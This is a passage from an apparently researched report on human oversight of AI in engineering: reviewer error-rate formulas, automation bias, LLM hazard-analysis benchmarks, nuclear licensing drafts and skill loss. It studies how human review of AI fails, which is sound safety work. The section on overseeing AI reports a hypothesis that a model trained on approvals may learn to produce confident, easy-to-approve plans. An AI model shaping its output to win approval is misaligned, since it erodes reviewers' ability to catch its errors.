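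The more recent paper *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models made less experienced physicians more accurate at diagnosing rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the gain. Less experienced physicians, the group that benefited most from good advice here, were also the worst at rejecting bad advice in the radiology experiment.

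### When a reviewer makes the system safer

The earlier comparison between using the AI and doing without it left out good advice that a reviewer rejects. To include it, let *e* be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches and puts right, *f* the share of correct recommendations that she overrides, and *h* the chance that what she does instead is wrong. The error rate of the model and reviewer together is

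e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fh.

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she introduces. If everyone simply followed the model, the error rate would be *e*, so the reviewer helps only if

ec > (1 − e)fh.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer catches 30% of its errors, and she overrides 2% of its correct recommendations and is wrong in half of those cases. The combined error rate is

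0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0169,

or about 1.7%. She has removed 0.3 errors per 100 recommendations and added about one. To do more good than harm, she would have to catch more than 99% of the model's errors.

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer reduces the error rate to 7.9%, and she would help as long as she caught more than 9% of the errors. A better model is harder for a reviewer to improve on, unless she also becomes more reluctant to override it.

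A safe alternative makes an even bigger difference. If the engineer rejects a sound thin-webbed beam and uses an ordinary one, *h* is close to zero. If the operator shuts the plant down instead of following his instinct, and a shutdown again goes badly wrong one time in 100, he needs to catch only about 2% of the model's errors to make it safer.

| Model's error rate (*e*) | Correct advice overridden (*f*) | Chance that the override is wrong (*h*) | Share of errors the reviewer must catch |
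|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% | More than 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% | More than 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | Impossible |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | More than 45% |

The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct output. If they had acted on every objection, and half of their objections to correct output had led to wrong decisions, their 44% would have fallen just short of the 45% in the last row. If they could instead fall back on a safe alternative that fails one time in 100, they would prevent more errors than they caused as long as the AI was wrong more than about once in 440 recommendations.

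In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, students avoided some of an aid's errors but made nearly as many of their own when the aid was right. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so someone who always obeyed it would have made 12 errors. On average, the students avoided 5.6 of those but responded wrongly, or not at all, to about five of the other 88 events. They made 11.3 errors in total, slightly fewer than if they had always obeyed the aid and clearly fewer than the 16.3 made by students who had no aid.

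People may catch a smaller share of errors in real use than in experiments, because experimenters plant errors far more often than a good model would make them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical emergencies, used three wrong recommendations out of 12. It explains that too few would leave little to measure, and too many would make participants distrust the system. Someone who meets one error in 100 recommendations, after months of good advice, is probably less alert than someone who meets one every few minutes.

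The formula also assumes that the reviewer corrects each error she catches. Suppose instead that she can tell something is wrong but must then rely on instinct, which is wrong half the time. If the AI's advice is wrong 1% of the time and she overrides 2% of its correct advice, she could not make the system safer even if she caught every error. This supports Chiodo and colleagues' distinction between someone who corrects an output and someone who can only abort the task.

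The formula counts every error as equally bad. If each of the model's errors would cause an explosion and each bad override would spoil a batch of chemicals, a plant should accept many bad overrides to prevent one explosion. If an explosion is 100 times as bad as a spoiled batch, the first reviewer in the table needs to catch only about 1% of the model's errors rather than 99%.

A reviewer may also change how many errors reach her. Engineers who know that a strict colleague will read the result may write a better specification for the model and check its inputs. Or they may take less care because they expect her to find any mistakes. The formula leaves out both effects, as well as accountability. A client or a licensing board may want a named engineer to answer for the beam even if her review doesn't make it safer. A firm that also wants her to catch errors needs to measure how well she does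 so.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

In a second experiment, Skitka and her colleagues tested 144 students on the same simulator, in 48 pairs and 48 crews of one. Some were told in training that they must verify every instruction, and for half of the crews the aid displayed "Verify" with each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did adding a second person. Cortis and colleagues want an independent reviewer for high-risk engineering work, which is different from a co-pilot who watches the same screen. But the result is a reason not to assume that a second person's approval doubles the protection.

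Students whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. But the first group missed just as many of the events that the aid did not announce.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people over-rely on an AI less if they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. For hazard analysis, Siddique likewise recommends ordering the work to protect the engineer's own thinking from the AI's suggestions. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. They were hard to mislead, but they also made little use of good advice. The experiment does not show how much of this was due to the order of work.

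Even the operator could manage a short version, by taking a few seconds to write down "increase the cooling" before he reads the advice.

Explanations from the model can increase a reviewer's over-reliance on its advice, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the task. An engineer can check a set of balanced forces by adding them up, which she can't do with a fluent paragraph about dents. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, also cites research that links more elaborate explanations to greater over-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors' advantage over the public was no longer significant when the AI gave only its reasoning as an explanation.

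Showing people the AI's confidence may be more useful. In an experiment on high-stakes decisions, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, while showing the AI's past performance seemed to increase it. A confidence figure helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong, which is hardest to ensure for disturbances or designs unlike any in the model's training data.

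*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three models from other developers. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). The trial cannot show which of the cues raised the scores. It suggests that an outside warning about a particular answer helps more than general advice to be careful, but the quality of the warning depends on the quality of the other models.

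The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work. Many engineering systems make it easier to accept a design than to reject it, for example by requiring a single click to approve it but a written justification to refuse it. Requiring a short justification for both would remove that difference.

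**Planted errors.** Experimenters plant errors to measure how well people catch them, and engineering firms could do the same. A firm could slip known mistakes into some of the designs its reviewers receive and remove any they missed before the designs went further. An industrial plant could run the test in a simulator, where wrong advice can do no harm. Skitka found that students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often were less likely to follow them, so regular exposure to errors might keep reviewers alert. It might also make them reject more correct advice, so the firm would need to count both the planted errors they catch and the sound designs they reject.

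Whether such a test is practical depends on the catch rate the firm needs to prove. If a reviewer catches six of 20 varied planted errors, the firm can be reasonably confident that she catches more than the 9% required when the model is wrong one time in ten. If the model is wrong one time in 100 and there is no safe alternative, she would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row before the firm could be 95% confident that she catches more than 99%.

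## Safety analysis, where nobody can confirm that the list of hazards is complete

A firm can test its reviewers by planting a wrong figure in a design. It is harder to test them on a hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, because the worst error in such an analysis is usually a hazard that nobody wrote down.

The hazard analysis for the vessel in the operating case might list a failed cooling pump, a feed valve that sticks open and a blocked relief line, but leave out what happens if the stirrer stops and somebody restarts it. While the stirrer is off, fresh feed collects in the vessel without reacting. When the stirrer restarts, the feed mixes in and reacts all at once. An engineer who reads the analysis can confirm that every hazard on the list is real, but she cannot tell from the list that one is missing. The operator may face the resulting disturbance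 years later and have no procedure that fits it.

For each hazard, the analysis normally gives the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and often a risk rating. Engineers use it to decide which alarms, automatic shutdowns and training the plant needs, so a hazard missing from the list may get no protection.

Siddique argues that a safety analysis has no answer key. Before a system is in use, nobody can confirm that the list of hazards is complete, and reports of incidents that might reveal gaps often stay in company files. Competent engineers also disagree, and Siddique expects five of them to draw five different fault trees for the same system. Researchers therefore usually test AI models by comparing their output with an analysis by experts. If the experts missed a hazard, a model loses no points for missing it too and may lose points for finding it.

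### How AI models perform on hazard analysis

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. According to *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), a chemical plant must have a HAZOP before it starts operating and revise it every few years. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four leading models. According to Siddique, only 19 to 37% of the scenarios they produced were semantically valid (roughly, they made sense), so a team using them would have had to discard most of them.

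In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system component by component, listing how each one, such as the stirrer motor, could fail and what would follow. *From Documents to Database* (2025) asked a small language model where 12 types of equipment could fail and compared its answers with experts' lists. When the model had a complete reference document, 99% of its entries matched the experts' and it found 84% of theirs. Without documents it did far worse. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) found a similar difference in AI-written reports on engine faults. The reports covered 34% of the causal chains in an FMEA when the model relied on its own knowledge, and still only 71% when it had the FMEA to work from.

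These models were much better at extracting hazards from existing documents than at identifying hazards without them. That is a serious limitation for a new design, which has no such documents. But a model that misses many hazards can still find some that people overlooked, as ChatGPT did in a study described in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025).

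Fault-tree analysis starts from an accident, such as a burst vessel, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could diagnose a fault by following a finished tree. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, but models that took a wrong branch almost never detected the mistake. Drawing a tree from scratch is presumably harder than following one.

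Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every component works correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if somebody omitted it, took it when it was unsafe, or got its timing or duration wrong. Restarting the stirrer at the wrong time, for example, can be dangerous even though the motor responds correctly to the operator's command.

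*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. It concluded that ChatGPT was inadequate without human intervention but might outperform experts if people designed the process carefully. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) still found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models worked alone. In another study that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

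The largest recent test comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in industrial projects. The full set has 3,000 cases, all about a drivetrain that produces force when it should not. Each case describes the road, weather, speeds and people nearby. The models had to describe what would happen and then rate the risk.

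The models usually scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people in danger, but none scored above 0.2 for identifying the chain of events that endangered them. The risk rating determines how strict the later safety work must be, and the best result matched the experts' rating in 53% of cases. No model scored above 0.261 on macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. The experts are a reasonable standard because the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of their judgements.

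Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of hazards that needed special safety measures but that the models rated as needing none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

Wu and colleagues supplied the fault and the scenario in every case, so even this newest benchmark measures how well models analyse a hazard they are given, not whether they would have thought of the fault or the scenario themselves.

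### A licence document in a day

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced on 26 March that an AI tool had produced a 208-page draft licensing document in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. The tool, Everstar's Gordian, converted the department's preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor from the form that the department's own approval process requires into the form that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires for a commercial licence.

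According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the draft corresponds to one chapter of an application. Experts wrote the safety analyses that the tool used and the instructions that made it cite its sources and check its work. An expert who reviewed the result called it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version for others to correct.

The experiment shows that a model can save a lot of drafting time, although the one-day figure does not include the review or any corrections. It provides little evidence of whether a model can find hazards, because the tool's task was to convert an existing analysis. A department spokesperson said the output was incomplete because the preliminary analyses were incomplete, not because of a fault in the tool. That is fair, but it means a hazard missing from the source could easily be missing from the licence application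 as well.

The department also says that the tool "comprehensively identified" information that was missing for an application. An expert can check that claim against the regulator's requirements for what an application must contain, but she has no comparable list of the hazards of a new reactor.

The spokesperson told Nuclear News that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. If the chemical vessel normally runs between 90 and 100 °C and has a safe limit of 130 °C, a document that gave 130 °C as the top of the normal range would let operators run it with no margin. A reviewer who only checked that each number appeared in the source would miss the error, because 130 °C does appear there.

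The department's announcement mentions that AI could cut writing and review times by as much as 50%. That figure is a projection from *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a test of a different tool, made by Microsoft. The tool would write a preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility that already has an approved one. Safety analysts who had no part in the approved version would compare the two. Later, department staff would review an AI-written version as if it were a real submission.

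This would be a much better test, because it could show how many known hazards the tool leaves out. But Sinha Roy and colleagues plan to choose the tool's source documents with help from the approved analysis and the people who wrote it. Nobody can do that for a new reactor, so the tool would probably do worse on one.

### Whether engineers learn the plant by writing about it

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf object to using generative AI for this work at all. In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), published four months before the experiment, they argue that a licensing document is only a means of getting the people responsible for a plant's risks to understand and control them. When somebody wants to change the feed rate, an engineer will probably remember what a stopped stirrer does to the vessel if she worked it out herself, but she may not if she only approved a paragraph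 about it.

They also doubt that review can make up for the loss. They argue that even nuclear experts would struggle to find subtle errors and omissions in convincing text, and that careful review might take longer than writing the document without AI. Their evidence for the extra time is weak because it comes from a study of experienced programmers, who worked 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. They also cite a more relevant review by two NASA researchers, who found no studies of how automating safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work, and warned that the change might "set the human up to fail". So in March 2025 nobody had good evidence that human review works, though this doesn't show that it fails.

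In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the institute has since called for a federal ban. Neither Guerra nor Khlaaf opposes nuclear power. In *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says it is safe because people spend so much time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong.

The agencies and developers have not answered this argument directly, but they describe a process in which experts remain in charge. The Department of Energy summarises it as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and its spokesperson said that experts would spend less time drafting and more time refining and reviewing. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told a symposium that the agency's experts are "always validating" AI output, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. FedScoop's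 *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the commission describes its adoption of AI as "metered" and does not intend its internal chatbot to replace experts.

According to these statements, experts will check the documents, but Guerra and Khlaaf mainly question whether checking teaches an engineer as much as writing. The department could better reply that experts in its experiment had already done the preliminary analysis, and would have learned little more about the reactor by spending a month converting it to another format. That reply works for the March experiment but not for the longer-term plan, which Nuclear News also describes, to have AI write preliminary safety analyses as well.

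The loss of understanding would matter most at a plant with few staff. 404 Media reports that Rian Bahran, a Department of Energy official, has estimated that AI-controlled plants would need less than 5% human intervention in normal operation. Khlaaf objected to combining that aim with AI-generated safety analysis. The remaining staff would have to step in mainly when something unusual happened, and would have had less practice in thinking about what could happen.

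### Siddique's competence shadow

Siddique tries to quantify how an engineer's thinking narrows when she reads an AI's analysis before doing her own. This narrowing, called the "competence shadow", has four causes, each of which leaves her with only a fraction of her normal ability to find hazards that the AI missed.

| Cause | At the chemical plant | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI sorts hazards by component, so she does not think about the order in which people do things | 0.8 |
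| Attention | She spends most of her time checking the listed hazards | 0.3 |
| Self-doubt | She thinks of the stirrer but drops it because the AI did not mention it | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Her manager cuts the analysis from 40 hours to 24 because the AI's draft took minutes | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, these fractions leave her with 0.1008, or about a tenth, of her ability. Let *H* be the share of all hazards that she would find alone and *A* the share that the AI finds. If she keeps everything valid on the AI's list and adds what she can, the two of them find

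A + (1 − A) × 0.1008 × H.

In Siddique's example, *H* is 0.85 and *A* is 0.65, which gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 = 0.68. An engineer who would have found 85% of the hazards alone therefore ends up with a list that contains 68% of them.

Siddique compares this with three other ways of organising the work. In the first, people and the AI analyse the system separately, and then a lead analyst combines their lists. In the second, the AI does only clerical work, such as formatting and cross-references. In the third, the engineer finishes her own analysis and then asks the AI what she has missed. The table applies Siddique's formulas to one engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone and to another who would find 20%. The last two rows are for comparison.

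| Order of work | Share of hazards found | H = 0.85 | H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then the engineer | A + (1 − A) × 0.1008 × H | 68.0% | 65.7% |
| Separately | 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − H) × (1 − A) | 84.3% | 68.4% |
| AI does clerical work only | 0.985 × H | 83.7% | 19.7% |
| Engineer first, then the AI | H + (1 − H) × 0.49 × A | 89.8% | 45.5% |
| Engineer alone | H | 85.0% | 20.0% |
| Both full lists, with unrelated gaps | 1 − (1 − H) × (1 − A) | 94.8% | 72.0% |

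In the formula for separate work, 0.12 is the share of hazards that everybody misses because of shared blind spots. The 0.985 allows for clerical tasks that turn out to involve a safety decision, as when the Department of Energy's tool confused limits with operating ranges. The 0.49 is the product of two assumed figures: the AI keeps 70% of its ability to find new hazards after seeing the engineer's list, and she accepts 70% of what it adds.

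### Testing the formulas

Siddique acknowledges that these fractions are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The formulas also count only missing hazards. They leave out the harm from an AI that overwhelms the engineer with false hazards, although the HAZOP results suggest that this is a real problem.

Some of the published figures need correcting. For AI-first work to be at least as good as the engineer alone, *A* must be at least

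H × (1 − 0.1008) / (1 − 0.1008 × H) = 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.9143 = 0.84.

The paper gives 0.74, but the correct figure strengthens its warning. The AI would have to find almost as many hazards as the engineer would before reviewing its list worked as well as doing the analysis herself.

The paper also reports 88% for separate work, 20 points more than for AI-first work, but it compares three analysts with one reviewer. Three reviewers who started from the AI's list would find 73%, a gap of 15 points. With one person in each case, the gap is 16 points, so most of the advantage remains. However, little of the 88% is due to the AI, since the same formula gives 87.8% for the three analysts without it.

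When one analyst and the AI work separately, the formula gives 84.3%, slightly less than the 85% she would find alone. This cannot be right, because adding a second list to hers cannot remove a hazard from it. The formula subtracts the shared blind spots from her result even though her 85% should already reflect them. It would give her only 77.5% if the AI found nothing, so by this formula the AI adds about seven points.

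The advantage of letting the engineer go first depends heavily on how long she has. With the full time, she finds 90% of the hazards if she goes first and 70% if the AI does. Siddique says that time pressure can also affect her initial analysis, but the formula omits this effect. If her manager cuts her time by the same 40%, she finds 51% alone and 66.6% with the AI's help, slightly less than the 68% from AI-first work. A firm that has the engineer go first but then shortens the schedule could lose the whole benefit.

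### A reviewer who could not have done the analysis

An engineer who would find 20% of the hazards alone is close to the reviewer in premise 3, who could not have solved the problem herself. Under these assumptions, the engineer's review raises the share of hazards found from the AI's own 65% to 65.7%, so the list she signs is almost exactly the AI's.

She still does far better with the AI, because alone she would miss four out of five hazards. In Siddique's formulas, AI-first work makes a good analyst worse and a poor one much better. As with the reproduction rule, the value of banning AI-first work depends on whom the firm would use instead.

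Letting her go first gives only 45.5%, which seems to contradict the paper's main advice. This happens because the assumptions are inconsistent. When the AI goes first, she keeps every valid hazard it lists, but when she goes first, she rejects 30% of its additions. An engineer with little knowledge of the plant has no good reason to reject them. If she and the AI worked separately, had unrelated gaps and kept both lists in full, they would find 72%. She would then add seven percentage points, about ten times what she adds as a reviewer.

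Keeping everything means that somebody must sort the real hazards from the false ones. If an AI's list is as poor as those in the HAZOP study, this could take a specialist longer than a fresh analysis. A sensible compromise would be to let the engineer add hazards freely but remove one of the AI's only if she can give a specific reason.

### Advice that does not depend on the numbers

The advice to analyse first and look at the AI's list afterwards still holds after these corrections, provided that the engineer keeps the time for her own analysis and does not dismiss the AI's additions too easily. If she writes down the stirrer before she sees the AI's list, the AI's failure to list it cannot stop her from thinking of it. The advice is also consistent with the experiments in which people relied less on an AI after recording their own answers. She can improve on Siddique's version by not showing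 the AI her list, so that it does not simply follow how she divided up the plant.

Siddique also recommends that assessors ask who produced each part of an analysis and in what order, because a table an engineer worked out can look identical to one she only approved. This takes little effort if the firm keeps dated copies of both lists.

Separate lists also give a rough idea of how many hazards are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the engineer lists 40 real hazards and the AI lists 30, with 24 on both lists, the AI has found 60% of hers. If its 30 are also 60% of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total. The combined list has 46, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are hard for both of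 them to think of. If she had read the AI's list first, more of her hazards would have matched it and the estimate would have been too low.

A firm could also measure the competence shadow directly. It could take an AI's draft list of hazards for a plant it knows well, delete ten of the hazards, and give the draft to some of its engineers while others start with a blank page. On Siddique's assumptions, a good engineer would find eight or nine of the ten starting from a blank page and about one starting from the draft.

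## How the ability to work without AI is lost and how it can be tested

An engineer can find eight or nine hazards out of ten from a blank page only if she still knows how to analyse a plant on her own. If an AI model does most of that work for her, she may gradually forget how. A team could satisfy the reproduction rule on the day it adopts a model and fail it five years later, even with the same people and software. A licence an engineer earned years ago is weak evidence that she can still analyse a plant without the model.

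### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained how operators in process plants and aircraft cockpits lose the ability to work without automation. In her account, a designer who considers the operator unreliable tries to replace him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate, which tends to be the routine work, and leaves the operator with the rest. The operator now has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

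An operator who only watches an automated plant loses practice. Bainbridge cites research in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new output with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so after some years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. His understanding fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. People develop this understanding only by applying it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute.

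Finally, he takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

If the operator in the chemical plant adjusts the cooling clumsily, his corrections may add to the temperature swings, and he will find it hard to tell the original fault from his own mistakes. His AI only gives advice, but that doesn't help much. Bainbridge notes that someone who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than someone who works out the actions himself, and gets no practice in thinking.

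She also worried about the next generation of operators. Many automated plants in 1983 relied on people who had learned their skills by operating manually, and their successors would never have that chance. Experts losing their skills is a different problem from beginners never developing them, and the evidence for each comes from different studies.

### Experts who stop practising

Much of the research on experts is about pilots. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so this doesn't prove that lack of practice made anyone worse.

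Gan and Gan also cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation retain their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight. This is discouraging for engineers, whose work is nearly all thinking. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

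The closest evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the system was on.

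The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might have caused the drop.

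The examinations with AI give some support to this explanation. The doctors found growths in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although previous trials suggest that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. But the doctors may also have become less careful in all their examinations, with the AI making up for only part of the decline.

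Three months is a short time to lose a skill after an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues make the same point when they argue that the passage of time alone is unlikely to have changed the doctors' skills. They suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but had stopped using it fully, and an employer could probably fix that faster than real forgetting.

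### Beginners who never learn

A beginner with AI can produce good work and learn little from it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), randomised experiments reliably show that AI improves people's performance while they use it. Finding out what they learn is harder, because the large records of AI use contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, and the experiments that do measure it have about a thousand participants at most.

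In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library. Gan and Gan report that AI assistance could affect how well the programmers learned it, depending on how they used the AI. They add that the study provides evidence about forming a skill and does not show how fast an expert's ability to check work declines over the years.

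*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles in three phases. They worked alone in the first and last phases and could ask for simulated AI help in the middle one. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less.

The effect may depend on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice associated with AI was linked to slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newcomers who reached one of those competitions, those who shifted more towards this style had better results without AI. The paper attributes this to selection, because qualifying favours people who use AI to practise better and excludes those who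 let it replace practice. An engineering firm could select in a similar way by testing trainees without AI before letting them review a model's designs.

### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent gathers the evidence and weighs the options, and the person approves the result. She gets less practice at doing either herself, so her judgement weakens and she approves more readily. If the developer then uses her approvals to train the next version, the model may learn to write confident, simple plans that are easy to approve, which would make her job even harder.

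This is a position paper, and its evidence on lasting decline includes programmers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Neither measures how many errors a reviewer catches after years of reviewing. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This distinction applies better to the operator than to the structural engineer, who reviews a finished design.

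Working with imperfect tools can also build skill. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work safely with tools that are not always dependable. They learn from daily use and from colleagues where each tool goes wrong and how to work around it. The reproduction rule does not count this skill, although it may be the one a reviewer needs most.

But those controllers were still directing the aircraft themselves. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes AI agents that could either recommend actions to a controller or control the traffic while she supervises. The warnings it cites about skill loss concern the supervising role.

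### Skills that people can afford to lose

Engineers used to multiply with slide rules, and few could do so today. Losing this skill has made nobody less safe, because an engineer whose calculator breaks can borrow another. However, a slide rule shows only the digits of an answer, so its users had to estimate the answer's size to place the decimal point. That habit is still useful without the slide rule, and the engineer in the design case relies on it when she checks a bending moment by hand.

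Gan and Gan similarly argue that an organisation has to preserve people's ability to detect errors, but not every task through which they learned it. Simulations or exercises may replace some of these tasks. An organisation that can safely postpone a decision, stop the work or bring in an expert in time may not need to keep the ability.

Their economic simulation suggests that letting skill decline can be a reasonable choice, even when managers foresee the loss and bear the full cost of any errors. It compares organisations whose automated checkers differ in quality. "Long-run" in the table includes the times when the checker is down.

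| | Weakest checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Long-run share of errors missed | 15.0% | 8.8% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice and is very vulnerable when the checker fails, yet it misses fewer errors overall. None of these figures was measured. They also depend on the assumption that errors are no more common when the checker is down, which may be wrong for a chemical plant, where the disturbance that makes the AI fail could also threaten to burst the vessel.

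### Measuring the operator's fallback

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a documented fallback does not protect anyone unless people are available to do the work, remain competent to do it without AI, and practise often enough.

Some regulators already require practice. Gan and Gan report that US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take an operating test every year. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. A shift spent following a model's advice would presumably count towards a reactor operator's total, so a plant that uses AI should record unaided work separately.

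One proposal from 2026 would have chemical plants show that they can run for 72 hours without AI. It suggests deciding in advance when to switch the AI off, who may do it, and how quickly staff must regain control. Applied to the operating case, such a test could cover five things:

| Measure | In the operating case | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers for switching the AI off | A failed sensor, swings that grow after the AI's advice, pressure close to the shutdown limit, or the operator's own suspicion | Operators disagree about whether a past event was a trigger |
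| Authority | The operator can switch it off at once, and the shift supervisor decides how long it stays off | He phones somebody for permission |
| Time to stable manual control | Minutes until temperature and pressure stay within their limits | It takes longer than the vessel can safely wait |
| Error rate without AI | Faults missed and false alarms raised in simulated disturbances | It is worse than before the plant adopted AI |
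| Share of staff drilled | Operators on every shift who have practised in the past year | The night shift never has |

The proposal gives a hypothetical example. An AI has helped run a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, for three years. It then starts recommending settings that make the column unstable, and the staff switch it off. They expect to steady the column within 15 to 30 minutes but realise that it could take much longer. Newer staff are unsure of the normal manual settings, nobody is filtering the alarms, and one junior operator knows manual operation only from training slides. The example is a good reason to hold such an exercise, but it is not evidence of what a real one would find because its outcome was invented.

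Even half an hour would be too long for the chemical plant operator. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has left the process to an AI may lack that feel when he suddenly needs it. The plant should therefore base its time limit on how fast the vessel can heat up.

Seventy-two hours may also be more than this plant needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many air traffic control organisations have a basic backup in case their main system becomes unusable. It provides just enough functions to land every aircraft safely as soon as possible, not to keep normal traffic moving. Likewise, if the vessel has a safe shutdown, the operator only needs to be able to reach it without AI. A hospital or a power grid has to keep running, so it has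 more reason to practise working without AI for three days.

The error rate needs some care, because an operator who treats every reading as a fault will never miss one. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure that takes account of false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

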